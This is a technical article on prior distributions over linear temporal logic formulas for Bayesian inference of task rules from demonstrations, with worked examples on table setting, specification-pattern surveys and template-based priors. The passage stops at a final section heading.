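# Prior distributions over temporal logic formulas for inferring rules from behaviour

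## How a rule is inferred from behaviour, and what the prior contributes

Specification inference means watching a person or a system act and stating the rule behind the behaviour in a formal language. Engineers want such rules because formal verification tools, which prove that a program or a machine meets its requirements, need those requirements in exact form. Writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone (Neider and Roy, 2025, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*). Roboticists also want them because a robot that can tell an acceptable execution of a task from an unacceptable one can try executions that nobody has shown it.

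Rules are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Infinitely many LTL formulas agree with any finite set of observations, so a learner needs more than the observations to choose among them. For this, a Bayesian learner relies largely on a prior distribution, which gives each formula a probability before the learner sees any behaviour.

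### Traces and formulas

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "the plate is in place". A trace is a finite sequence of time steps, each listing which atomic propositions are true. Raw recordings contain measurements, so someone has to supply a function that turns them into truth values. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) used motion capture to track people setting a dinner table, and counted the proposition for each dish as true whenever the dish was within a set tolerance of its final position. The choice of propositions already limits what a learner can infer. Without a proposition about which hand carries the plate, for example, it cannot infer a formula about which hand carries it.

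LTL combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→), and adds operators that refer to time. In the examples below, p stands for "the plate is in place", f for "the fork is in place" and c for "the arm is touching the candle".

| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | step i is not the last, and φ is true at step i + 1 | X p: the plate is in place one step from now |
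| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F p: the plate is in place at some point |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬c: the arm never touches the candle |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j, with j at least i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | ¬f U p: the plate gets into place, and the fork is not in place before then |

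Step numbering starts at 0. A trace satisfies a formula, or the formula fits the trace, when the formula is true at step 0. Pnueli's logic was for infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi examined how the logic changes when traces are finite in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), and the table uses their definitions.

X φ is false at the last step of a finite trace whatever φ is, so G X p is false on every finite trace. An alternative is the "weak next", which is always true at the last step; *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, describes both versions. Formulas with different meanings on infinite traces can also be equivalent on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G p ("from some point on, p always holds") and G F p ("at every point, p holds then or later") both reduce to "p holds at the last step", so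 no amount of finite behaviour can distinguish them.

### Many formulas fit the same behaviour

*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a three-step trace in which p is true at every step. The formulas G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p all fit this trace, but they are very different rules for a robot. If p means that a plate is in its place, G p requires the plate to be there at every step, F p requires it to be there at least once, and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p requires it to be there for the first three steps and allows anything afterwards.

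Other traces would distinguish the three formulas. Adding a fourth step without p makes G p false but leaves the other two true. If p first becomes true at the second step, only F p is true. A one-step trace with p satisfies G p and F p but not the third formula, because there is no next step. But G p and the third formula agree on all traces of exactly three steps, so a learner that sees only three-step traces cannot distinguish those two, however many it collects.

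More varied data help only up to a point. Demonstrations are normally examples of acceptable behaviour, and Neider and Roy call learning from such examples alone ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits is "true", which every trace satisfies. Examples of unacceptable behaviour rule out "true", but they do not determine the rule either. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that, over finite traces, a finite set of examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable can single out a formula and its equivalents in only a few weak fragments of LTL.

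In one of their examples, the true rule is F p ("p eventually holds"), and the longest trace in the collection has length n. The formula "p holds at one of the first n steps" agrees with F p on every trace the learner has. A longer trace in which p first holds after step n would rule out this formula, but the same formula with a larger n would then agree with F p on all the traces.

The same traces can narrow down the rule further when the learner considers fewer formulas. For the rule p ∧ X p ("p at the first two steps"), ten Cate and colleagues give three labelled traces of two steps each: one with p at both steps, which is acceptable, and two with p only at the first or only at the second, which are unacceptable. Among formulas built with "next" and "and" alone, p ∧ X p is the only one that fits these traces, up to equivalence. If the learner also allows "or", (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits too, since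 q is false throughout all three.

Non-Bayesian learners must also choose among formulas that fit the data, and they commonly choose by size. Neider and Gavran's *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) defines the task as finding a smallest formula consistent with labelled examples. Neider and Gavran acknowledge that several non-equivalent formulas can tie for smallest, and they don't rank them. For example, F p and G p are the same size, since each has one operator and one proposition.

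### Bayes' rule for formulas

A Bayesian learner can keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each. It needs two numbers for every formula φ: the prior P(φ), and the likelihood P(D | φ), which is the probability of the demonstrations D if φ were the true rule. The posterior, the probability of φ after the demonstrations, is then

P(φ | D) = P(φ) × P(D | φ) / Σ P(ψ) × P(D | ψ),

where the sum runs over all formulas ψ under consideration and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. When the question is only which of two formulas is ahead, and by how much, the sum cancels:

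P(φ₁ | D) / P(φ₂ | D) = [P(φ₁) / P(φ₂)] × [P(D | φ₁) / P(D | φ₂)].

The second form shows the prior's contribution most clearly. If φ₂ is a hundred times as probable as φ₁ under the prior, the demonstrations must be a hundred times as probable under φ₁ as under φ₂ for the two formulas to be equally probable after the demonstrations are observed.

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues used this scheme to infer LTL rules for robot tasks in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. In *Bayesian Specification Inference*, Ankit Shah justifies reporting a whole distribution on the grounds that several formulas often explain all the demonstrations equally well, which a single answer would hide. A learner can also use the distribution to judge a new trace by adding up the posterior probabilities of the formulas that the trace satisfies. A total of 0.7 means a 70% chance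 that the trace is acceptable. When a planner or verification tool needs one formula, the usual choice is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula, which has the highest posterior probability.

### Support and weight

A prior fixes the support, which is the set of formulas with a probability above zero, and distributes probability within that set. Enough demonstrations can overturn a low prior probability if the likelihood separates the formulas. A formula with a prior probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the demonstrations, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

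The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, separates choosing the candidate rules from assigning them probabilities. He modelled how people guess a number concept from a few examples between 1 and 100. He first listed 5,083 candidate concepts, consisting of mathematical ones such as "even" or "powers of two" and every interval of consecutive numbers. He then assigned half the total probability to the mathematical concepts and half to the intervals, with more for intervals of medium length. "Powers of two except 32" is not on the list, so the model could not infer it even from a thousand examples each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64.

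The same thing can happen with temporal rules. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated scenarios, an agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order and could visit points 2 and 4 at any time. One of the three priors they compared covered only rules that put all the points in a single sequence. They left that prior out of this scenario because the true rule lay outside its support. If they had used it, demonstrations with points 2 and 4 in varying positions would have violated whichever sequence the learner chose.

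An experiment by Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, gives a rough idea of how much the difference between a prior's weights and its support matters. Their non-Bayesian learner keeps every formula up to a size limit that agrees with the labels so far, and asks a simulated teacher to label further traces on which two candidates disagree. The teacher also gives hints about the kind of rule to be learned, for instance that some required event is missing. The learner can use a hint to rank the candidates, which resembles changing a prior's weights, or to search only candidates of the hinted kind, which resembles restricting its support.

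Roy and Huang then deliberately supplied wrong hints. Using a wrong hint to rank formulas did no harm as long as the learner continued until no distinguishable rival formula remained. It found the rule in all 100 runs on unrestricted traces and all 80 in simulated environments. Using a wrong hint to restrict the search cut success to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80, and a more detailed kind of wrong hint cut it to 58 of 100. The learner widened its search only when no formula of the hinted kind fitted the labels, so a single wrong formula that happened to fit could keep it from finding the rule. Some of these failures were slight. In one, the learner returned F G a instead of G F a, which differs only on the empty trace.

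The ranking was harmless because the learner could keep asking questions, but weight can matter a great deal when it can't. In other runs, without hints, Roy and Huang let the learner stop once the three top-ranked rivals yielded no further question. On unrestricted traces, it then succeeded 64 times out of 100 when the rivals most similar to its current hypothesis were ranked first, and 100 times out of 100 when the least similar were ranked first. A robot with three demonstrations and nobody to question is much closer to the learner that stopped early.

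Widening the prior's support adds formulas that the demonstrations have to rule out. Designers therefore often narrow the support deliberately, for instance to combinations of a few common specification patterns.

### Two simple likelihoods

The prior's influence on the posterior depends on the likelihood that multiplies it. The true probability of a demonstration depends on the demonstrator's habits and the physics of the task, and a learner seldom knows either. Shah and colleagues therefore use two substitute likelihoods that require only the formula and the trace. Both have counterparts in Tenenbaum's work on number concepts.

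The satisfaction-only likelihood gives a demonstration the value 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it does not, where ε is a small number that allows for mistakes. Demonstrations can therefore rule out formulas they violate, but only the prior ranks the formulas that fit all of them. Those formulas have the same likelihood, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds however many demonstrations there are.

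Among concepts that fit the examples, the size-principle likelihood favours the more specific ones. Tenenbaum assumes that each example is a random draw from the true concept, so a concept with |h| members gives n examples the probability 1/|h|ⁿ. The examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit both "multiples of ten", which has 10 members up to 100, and "multiples of five", which has 20. Each example is twice as probable under the narrower concept, so the four together are sixteen times as probable.

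For temporal formulas, Shah and colleagues count clauses, the parts joined by "and". A formula with k clauses has 2ᵏ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of these makes the formula true. They treat the combinations as equally likely, so they make the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration proportional to 2ᵏ. An extra clause therefore multiplies the likelihood by 2ⁿ after n demonstrations, provided that all of them satisfy it. They set the penalty for a violation so that one violating demonstration cancels the contribution of four satisfying ones.

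Shah and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on a simulated task with four points to visit in a fixed order, and the results were as this arithmetic would suggest. The satisfaction-only version put much of the posterior on simple, uninformative formulas that had high prior probability and fitted everything. The size-principle version was better at recovering the complete rule.

That advantage depends on the demonstrations being acceptable. In Shah and colleagues' extension to unacceptable demonstrations, a formula with k clauses has 2ᵏ − 1 ways of being false, and the likelihood is proportional to 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ − 1). This favours shorter formulas instead, but only slightly, since the likelihood for three clauses is about 1.07 times that for four. Unacceptable demonstrations can therefore rule formulas out, but they do little to rank those that remain.

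Both likelihoods treat the recorded trace as correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) objects that sensors fail and data go missing, while most methods allow at best for wrong labels. Its method looks for a smallest formula that fits, for each recorded trace, at least one trace differing from it in at most a set number of truth values. In a Bayesian learner, uncertainty about the recording belongs in the likelihood. If ε is zero and the recording is wrong, the true rule can have a posterior of zero even though the prior included it.

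### The table example

Suppose a robot places a plate, a fork and a glass on an empty table, one at a time, and does not move them afterwards. The propositions p, f and g mean that the plate, fork and glass, respectively, are in place. The person guiding the robot wants all three on the table, with the plate placed before the fork, and does not care when the glass is placed. The person guides the robot through three demonstrations, each starting from the empty table.

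| Demonstration | Order | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plate, fork, glass | { }, {p}, {p, f}, {p, f, g} |
| 2 | plate, glass, fork | { }, {p}, {p, g}, {p, f, g} |
| 3 | glass, plate, fork | { }, {g}, {p, g}, {p, f, g} |

Three candidate rules are enough to show the difficulty, each adding one clause to the one before. R1 is the intended rule.

| Rule | Formula | Clauses | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
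| R0 | F p ∧ F f ∧ F g | 3 | place all three |
| R1 | R0 ∧ (¬f U p) | 4 | R0, and the plate before the fork |
| R2 | R1 ∧ (¬g U p) | 5 | R1, and the plate before the glass |

All three rules fit demonstrations 1 and 2, because the plate happened to go down first both times. In demonstration 3, the glass is in place one step before the plate, so ¬g U p is false. This is the only demonstration that rules out R2.

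Demonstrations that follow the intended rule, R1, can never rule out the looser R0, because every trace that satisfies R1 also satisfies R0. Under the satisfaction-only likelihood, the odds between R0 and R1 therefore stay at their prior value. Under the size-principle likelihood, each demonstration doubles the odds of R1 over R0. Each of the first two also doubles the odds of R2 over R1, although R2 is wrong.

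Counting clauses only approximates Tenenbaum's principle. R0 permits all six orders of the three objects, R1 permits three and R2 permits two. If demonstrators chose at random among the permitted orders, each fitting demonstration would favour R1 over R0 by a factor of 2, which matches the clause count, but R2 over R1 by a factor of only 1.5. The clause-based likelihood therefore favours the overly strict rule somewhat too much.

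## Limiting the candidates to common specification patterns

A prior's support can be limited to formulas whose shapes people have often needed before. Software engineers have collected such shapes, called specification patterns, since the 1990s. Each pattern combines a template, which is a formula with blanks for propositions, with a note on its purpose. Shah and colleagues took the templates for their table-setting experiments from the collection described next.

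### Eight patterns and five scopes

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett wrote *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999) for developers who had a verification tool but struggled with the logic it required. In one of their examples, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Writing this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators. They suspected that developers need only a small fraction of what such logics can express, and they described eight patterns. The last column below shows how often each pattern appeared in their survey of 555 real specifications.

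| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | G(p → F q) | 245 |
| Universality | p always holds | G p | 119 |
| Absence | p never holds | G ¬p | 85 |
| Existence | p holds at some point | F p | 26 |
| Precedence | q never holds before p has held | F q → (¬q U (p ∧ ¬q)) | 26 |
| Chain response | one sequence of events follows another | depends on length | 8 |
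| Chain precedence | one sequence of events comes before another | depends on length | 1 |
| Bounded existence | p holds exactly, at least or at most k times | depends on k | 1 |
| No pattern | | | 44 |

The formulas in the table apply to the whole run of a system. Each pattern can also have a narrower scope: before some event r, after some event q, between q and r, or after q until r, which applies even if r never occurs. For example, "p never holds" is G ¬p over the whole run, but G(q → G ¬p) after q and F r → (¬p U r) before r.

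The specifications came from published papers, researchers who answered a request for examples, and students' projects. A typical entry in the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* requires that when someone presses a landing button, the lift comes to that landing with its doors open. This is a Response pattern that applies over the whole run. Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response, Universality and Absence made up 81% of the sample, and 438 specifications applied to the whole run.

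Dwyer and colleagues counted matches generously, including variants, such as 41 response specifications that forbid some third event in between, and faulty specifications whose intended meaning was clear and fitted a pattern. More than half of the sample, 304 specifications, came from the authors, their collaborators and their students. That group wrote 139 of these after the pattern system existed, and all 139 matched. Without those 139, 372 of 416 specifications (89%) still matched, so the high coverage does not depend on them.

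The frequencies are less stable. Within the same group, the share of specifications with a narrower scope rose from 5% before the pattern system to 33% after it, and several of the more complex patterns appeared only afterwards. The specifications people write evidently depend on what their tools make easy.

### From software requirements to robot tasks

A designer could use the survey's counts to set prior probabilities, such as 44% for Response and 5% for Precedence. This would be a poor prior for the table example. The intended rule R1 joins three Existence clauses and one Precedence clause, and each of those patterns has a share of only 5%. Response would start more than nine times as probable as Precedence, but it cannot express any order among objects that stay where the robot puts them. If the plate and fork both stay in place, G(p → F f) requires only that the fork be there at the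 end if the plate is, and all six orders of placing the plate, fork and glass satisfy that.

The survey probably has many Response patterns because much of its software and hardware runs indefinitely and answers requests, unlike a task such as setting a table, which has an end.

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derived 22 patterns from 245 requirements in robotics papers, including patterns for visiting places in order and for patrolling them. When tested on 436 requirements from robot-programming tools, the catalogue could express 370.

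When Menghi and colleagues tested the patterns on finished formulas, only 424 of 1,216 LTL specifications written for the tool Spectra matched at first. Coverage rose to 92% after they added variants found in the same data, rewrote formulas that referred to the past, and counted 127 plain statements about the initial state. Spectra accepts only certain kinds of LTL formula, and they acknowledge that this shaped the frequencies they observed.

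Careful readers disagree about which pattern a requirement belongs to. Two of the authors independently assigned patterns to the 436 requirements. After setting aside the inexpressible or ambiguous ones, they had chosen the same patterns for only 112 of the remaining 268. A table of pattern frequencies based on such judgements would therefore depend on who made them.

Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, compared 116 requirements from the literature on space missions with an extended version of the robot catalogue. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern unchanged, and 34 of those were reactions to an event. Another 52 were variants of existing patterns. Five new patterns covered 18 more requirements, 11 of which described a mission moving from one phase to the next.

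In their frequency table, 36 of the 116 requirements applied only while the system was in a particular mode, which is much like having a narrower scope. Almost all the experts Etumi and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the new patterns did not cover error handling or recovery from failure. A literature survey can miss such requirements even when they are important in practice.

These surveys are good evidence for including a pattern in the prior's support, especially reactions, which recur in all three. They provide little basis for choosing specific weights, because the counts vary with the domain, the tool and the person classifying. They are even weaker evidence about the rules people follow in daily life, since all three samples consist of requirements for engineered systems.

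Coverage of single requirements also overstates coverage of whole tasks. A task's rule usually joins several requirements, and it lies in the prior's support only if they all fit a pattern. If each requirement has a 92% chance of fitting, independently of the others, a rule with five requirements has a 66% chance of lying in the support, and a rule with ten has a 43% chance.

### Seven templates and the formulas they allow

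*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) describes a Bayesian learner built on a short list of templates. Given two sets of traces, it looks for formulas that the first set satisfies and the second does not. The list uses two operators related to "until". "Weak until", φ W ψ, is like φ U ψ except that ψ need not occur if φ holds to the end. "Release", φ R ψ, requires ψ up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or to the end if φ never is.

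| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G p | p is true throughout |
| Eventuality | F p | p is true at some point |
| At most once | G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p is true during at most one unbroken interval |
| Stability | F G p ∧ G(p → (p W G ¬p)) | p becomes true at some point and then stays true |
| Until | p U q | p is true until q is, and q does become true |
| Response | G(p → X F q) | whenever p is true, q is true at some later step |
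| Precedence | (q ∧ ¬p) R (¬p) | p is true only after q has been true |

The list has no narrower scopes, chains or general bounds. In the 1999 survey, the five simplest patterns applied to the whole run account for 429 of the 555 specifications, so templates of this kind would cover at most roughly 77% of them. Absence also needs a negated proposition in the vocabulary, such as "striker not shot", because propositions go into the templates' blanks unchanged.

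Each candidate formula is a conjunction of any number of instances of one template. For example, G a ∧ G b ∧ G c is a candidate, but G a ∧ F b is not, because it mixes two templates. If the vocabulary V has |V| propositions, a template with n blanks has |V|ⁿ instances, since each blank can take any proposition. Each instance can be included or left out, so the template yields 2 to the power |V|ⁿ conjunctions, counting the empty one. With 20 propositions, a one-blank template yields 2²⁰ conjunctions, or about a million. A two-blank template has 400 instances and yields 2⁴⁰⁰ conjunctions, a number with 121 digits.

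This space is large, but it excludes the intended rule of the table example if the vocabulary contains only p, f and g, because no candidate requires both all three objects and the plate before the fork. Eventuality can require all three objects, which gives R0. Precedence can require the plate before the fork, but an empty table also satisfies that.

Adding negated propositions to the vocabulary avoids the restriction. ¬p U p is true exactly when p holds at some point, so (¬p U p) ∧ (¬f U f) ∧ (¬g U g) ∧ (¬f U p) is equivalent to R1 and uses a single template. However, doubling the vocabulary from three propositions to six raises the number of "until" conjunctions from 512 to about 69 billion.

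### Listing instead of weighting

A designer can also use templates without a prior. Texada, a tool presented in *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015), takes a log of traces and one template, and lists every way of filling the template's blanks that makes the formula true on all the traces. For example, from a small log of login attempts with only two guest logins, the template G(x → X F y) yields G(guest login → X F authorized), meaning that authorisation follows every guest login.

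Users of Texada can write their own templates or choose from 67 ready-made ones, as Lemieux and Beschastnikh explain in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (2015). Texada does not assign prior probabilities to the formulas it outputs. It can report a confidence score, which is, of the steps that could have falsified a formula, the share that did not. This score is calculated from the log and does not measure how plausible the rule was beforehand.

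Shah and colleagues object that Texada treats each distinct combination of true propositions as one new proposition, and that this makes the formulas hard to interpret. However, Texada has an option for several propositions at the same step, which Lemieux and Beschastnikh use in one of their examples.

The missing weights matter most when the log contains coincidences. In 87 traces of a program that stores items in a stack, Texada found that a call to remove an item came before every call to add one. Lemieux and Beschastnikh call this unusual, but the list doesn't show whether it is a rule of the program or a coincidence in those runs. They accept that correct and incorrect findings can be hard to tell apart and that users may need a way to filter the results.

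After the first two demonstrations of the table example, such a list would rank "plate before fork" and "plate before glass" equally. A Bayesian learner could already rank one above the other if its prior assigned them different probabilities.

### An excluded rule in air combat

The main drawback of a template set, weighted or not, is that it excludes rules the templates can't express. Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests on planning problems whose true rules they had drawn from the same seven templates. The true rule was therefore always in the prior's support, so accuracies of 0.94 to 1.00 show that the search worked, but not that the templates suit real rules.

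Their test on simulated air-combat exercises had no such guarantee. An expert divided 24 traces into 16 in which the pilots' side had gained and kept air superiority and 8 in which it had not. The vocabulary had 15 propositions. Within a second, the learner produced ten different explanations, each of which classified 23 of the 24 traces correctly (an accuracy of 0.96). One was that friendly losses always stay below 25% and nobody ever shoots at the strike aircraft. Another was that losses stay below 25% until the aircraft release their weapons.

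All ten were consistent with the expert's understanding of the mission. But when Kim and colleagues discussed the results with the expert, they found that the rule that perfectly separated the two sets needed clauses from different templates, so its prior probability was zero.

The likelihood would have clearly favoured that rule. In the benchmark tests, the learner gave each correctly classified trace a likelihood of 0.99 and each misclassified one 0.01. With those settings, a formula that classified all 24 exercises correctly would have had 99 times the likelihood of any of the ten, but its zero prior would still have ruled it out. The only hint of trouble in the output was an accuracy below 1, which a single mislabelled exercise would also have caused.

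The case is a good test of the usual reasons for using templates. One is that an unrestricted search takes too much computation. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each additional symbol, and that finding a smallest formula that fits is NP-hard even in very small fragments of the logic. When Kim and colleagues ran Neider and Gavran's learner, which uses no templates, on their planning problems, it reached its five-minute limit in 202 of 360 cases, while their own learner took less than five seconds.

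This justifies using templates, but not requiring every clause to use the same one. With 15 propositions, the seven templates have 735 instances. Joining up to three instances gives about 5.7 million formulas if they must all come from the same template, and about 66 million if they can come from different ones. Allowing different templates makes the space roughly twelve times as large, which is a small increase compared with the reduction from using templates at all.

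Raha and colleagues show that a learner can combine clauses of different shapes in practice. In their running example, a robot must visit an office before a waste container and never enter a wet area, and their method infers F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w. To do this, they give up the "until" operator and the guarantee of finding a smallest formula.

Templates also make the results readable, which Shah and colleagues give as a reason for using them. This benefit, too, remains when a formula mixes different templates. For example, "Losses always stay below 25%, and the aircraft eventually release their weapons" is as easy to read as a formula with two clauses of the same kind.

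The best argument for a smaller support is that it leaves fewer formulas for the demonstrations to rule out. Even within the narrow support, the 24 exercises could not separate ten explanations, and a wider one would have admitted many more formulas that fitted by luck. Shah and colleagues fitted what appear to be the same exercises with formulas that mix global, eventual and ordering clauses. For air superiority, their formula's F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.959 on the exercises used to infer it and 0.674 on held-out exercises.

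## Giving probabilities to formulas built from patterns

A list of templates determines which formulas a learner considers, but a prior must also include a probability for each formula. Nobody can assign millions of probabilities by hand, so designers write a generative model, which is a random procedure that produces formulas. A formula's prior probability is the chance that the procedure produces it. Shah and colleagues built one model for robot tasks, and Kim and colleagues built another for explaining differences between sets of traces. Both models have only a few settings, and some of these favour different formulas than their descriptions suggest.

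### Drawing "always" and "eventually" clauses

In the model of Shah and colleagues, a rule joins three kinds of clause: some conditions always hold, some subtasks eventually get done, and some subtasks come before others. The designer supplies lists of candidate conditions, such as "the arm is clear of the candle", and candidate subtasks, such as placing the plate. Each "always" or "eventually" clause is included with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. An "eventually" clause can also depend on the starting situation. For example, the dessert spoon has to be on the table only if the menu includes dessert.

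A probability of 0.8 means prior odds of 4 to 1 for including a clause, so if two formulas differ only by one "always" or "eventually" clause, the longer formula is four times as probable. This part of the prior therefore does not favor short rules. The simulated task with five threats to avoid and four points to visit has nine candidate clauses. The most probable selection includes all nine, with a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%, while the empty selection has a probability of about one in two million.

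Shah and colleagues describe the size-principle likelihood as counterbalancing the prior, so that with enough demonstrations, a restrictive formula with a low prior probability can become more probable than a simpler one with a higher prior probability. With their settings, the prior and the likelihood can conflict only over order clauses. For the other two kinds of clause, both favour the more restrictive formula.

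Suppose a candle stands at the far end of the table, and the person guiding the robot never goes near it in three demonstrations. The clause "the arm never touches the candle" starts with odds of 4 to 1, and each demonstration doubles them, giving 32 to 1. But the person may not care about the candle, in which case the rule would be needlessly strict. This matters little at a dinner table but more where the forbidden region blocks the best route. Shah and colleagues are lenient about the same kind of error in order clauses because superfluous ones over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour.

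The 4-to-1 odds also help to explain why, as demonstrations accumulated, they saw fewer and fewer different formulas in the posterior under the size-principle likelihood but not under the satisfaction-only likelihood. If all nine clauses fit every demonstration, the satisfaction-only likelihood leaves the odds of each clause at 4 to 1, however many demonstrations there are. The full selection of nine clauses then stays at 13%, and the other 511 selections, which each lack at least one clause, share the remaining 87%. Under the size principle, five demonstrations raise the odds of each clause to 128 to 1 and the probability of the full selection to 93%.

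### Three ways to draw an order

Order clauses can't be drawn independently, because the procedure might then require both the plate before the fork and the fork before the plate. Shah and colleagues instead draw a whole arrangement of the subtasks, then write one clause for every pair in which one subtask has to precede the other. A sequence of three subtasks gives three clauses, although one of them follows from the other two. Shah and colleagues offer three procedures for drawing the arrangement.

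**Single chain.** Shuffle the subtasks and require exactly that sequence. Each of the possible sequences is equally probable.

The sampler builds a set of chains by shuffling the subtasks and going through them one by one. After each subtask, it starts a new chain with probability 0.3 or continues the current one with probability 0.7. Order matters within a chain, but there are no constraints between chains.

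The forest prior shuffles the subtasks and adds them one by one to a collection of trees. Each new subtask either starts its own tree, with weight 5, or joins an existing tree, with weight equal to the number of subtasks already in it. If it joins a tree, it must come after the root subtask, and the procedure repeats the choice among the subtasks below the root. Subtasks on separate branches can come in any order. The scheme resembles the Chinese restaurant process, a standard statistical model in which new members are more likely to join large groups than small ones.

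For the table example, suppose the shuffle gives plate, fork, glass. In the forest procedure, the plate starts the first tree. The fork joins it with probability 1/6, because the weights are 1 for joining and 5 for a new tree. If it does, the tree has two members and the glass joins with probability 2/7. The glass then goes below the fork with probability 1/6, which gives the full order, or onto its own branch below the plate with probability 5/6. In the latter case, the plate has to come before both the fork and the glass, which can come in either order.

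This calculation, repeated for every shuffle and every choice with the published settings, gives the following probabilities. Each probability is for one specific order, and the second column shows the number of orders of that kind.

| Order required | Number of such orders | Single chain | Sets of chains | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.595 |
| one pair, such as plate before fork | 6 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
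| one object before both others | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| two objects both before the third | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a full sequence of all three | 6 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.0013 |

All three candidate rules in the table example require the three objects to be placed. This contributes the same factor of 0.8³ to each rule's probability, so the rules differ only in their order part. R0 has no order, R1 requires the plate to be placed before the fork, and R2 requires the plate to be placed before both other objects. The single chain excludes all three rules. Sets of chains give R1 almost the same probability as R0 and exclude the overly strict R2. Forests include all three but make R0 ten times as probable as R1.

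R1 has about the same probability with sets of chains (0.070) as with forests (0.060). The difference comes from the probability given to other formulas. Sets of chains put 49% on full sequences, which a few demonstrations in varying order soon rule out, while forests put 60% on having no order at all, which no demonstration can rule out.

None of the three procedures can require two subtasks to be finished before a third when those two may come in either order. Many ordinary tasks have this form. For example, the flour and the eggs must both be in the bowl before the mixer starts, but either can go in first. On their conference poster, Shah and colleagues state that the prior must give positive probability to all relevant formulas, and mention all possible arrangements before introducing the three restricted ones. The restrictions exclude a growing share of these arrangements as tasks get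 larger. For three subtasks, the single chain covers 6 of the 19 consistent orders, sets of chains cover 13 and forests cover 16. For five subtasks, they cover 120, 501 and 1,296 of 4,231.

### Which prior favours longer chains

Shah and colleagues write that the forest prior favours longer chains than the sets-of-chains prior does, and use this to explain why forests recovered more of the correct order from few demonstrations in one of their simulations. The printed algorithms and settings imply the opposite. For three subtasks, a draw from the forest prior contains 0.46 order clauses on average, against 1.89 for sets of chains. For five subtasks, where ten order clauses are possible, the averages are about 1.3 and 5.2.

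The difference is very large for long sequences. In the simulated task with four points to visit in a fixed order, the true order has a probability of 0.014 under sets of chains and about 0.000006 under forests, 2,400 times lower. With three subtasks, forests would contain as many order clauses as sets of chains only if the new-tree weight were below about 0.45, instead of 5.

The code may have differed from the printed version. The longer chains in the results may also have come from the likelihood, which increases with every extra clause that fits, or from the random search through the formulas. In any case, someone who reuses the published forest prior to favour long sequences will get one that mostly favours having no order.

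Forests sometimes give the true rule a higher probability than sets of chains do. In the dinner-table experiment, only three of the eight pieces had a required order: large plate, then small plate, then bowl. Forests give exactly this order a probability of about 0.00004, twice as much as sets of chains, because they more readily leave the other five pieces free. A designer who knows roughly how much of a task is ordered could set the break probability or the new-tree weight accordingly. Shah and colleagues kept both settings the same in all their evaluations.

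### Template, length and propositions

The second model is BayesLTL, the learner that Kim and colleagues present in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*. As described in the previous section, each of its formulas joins any number of instances of one template. Its generative model makes three choices:

1. It picks a template according to a set of template weights. A designer who would rather see "always" rules than "until" rules can give the "always" template a larger weight.
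2. It picks the number of clauses, N, from a geometric distribution, in which each additional clause multiplies the probability by 0.7.
3. It picks propositions for the blanks in each clause according to a set of proposition weights.

To compare formulas, BayesLTL gives each one a prior score, which is the product of the template's weight, the probability of N, and the average weight of the propositions in the formula, counting repeats. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.5 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c, and a two-blank template has the instances (a, b), (a, c) and (b, c). Each proposition appears twice, so the weights add up to 2.0, and dividing by the six blanks gives an average of 1/3.

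Kim and colleagues intend the factor of 0.7 to keep explanations concise and to prevent overfitting, in which a long formula just restates the input. Their example is a rule requiring a robot to hold block A at some point and block B at some point. Adding "eventually, the earth is round" leaves the rule's accuracy unchanged, since the addition is always true, but lowers its score by 30%.

The penalty protects only weakly against overfitting. With the error settings in the benchmark tests, a formula that classifies one more trace correctly has 99 times the likelihood. Twelve extra clauses multiply the prior probability by 0.7¹², or about 1/72. A formula could therefore add twelve clauses to fit a single odd trace and still have a higher posterior probability.

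### Why long formulas can hold most of the probability

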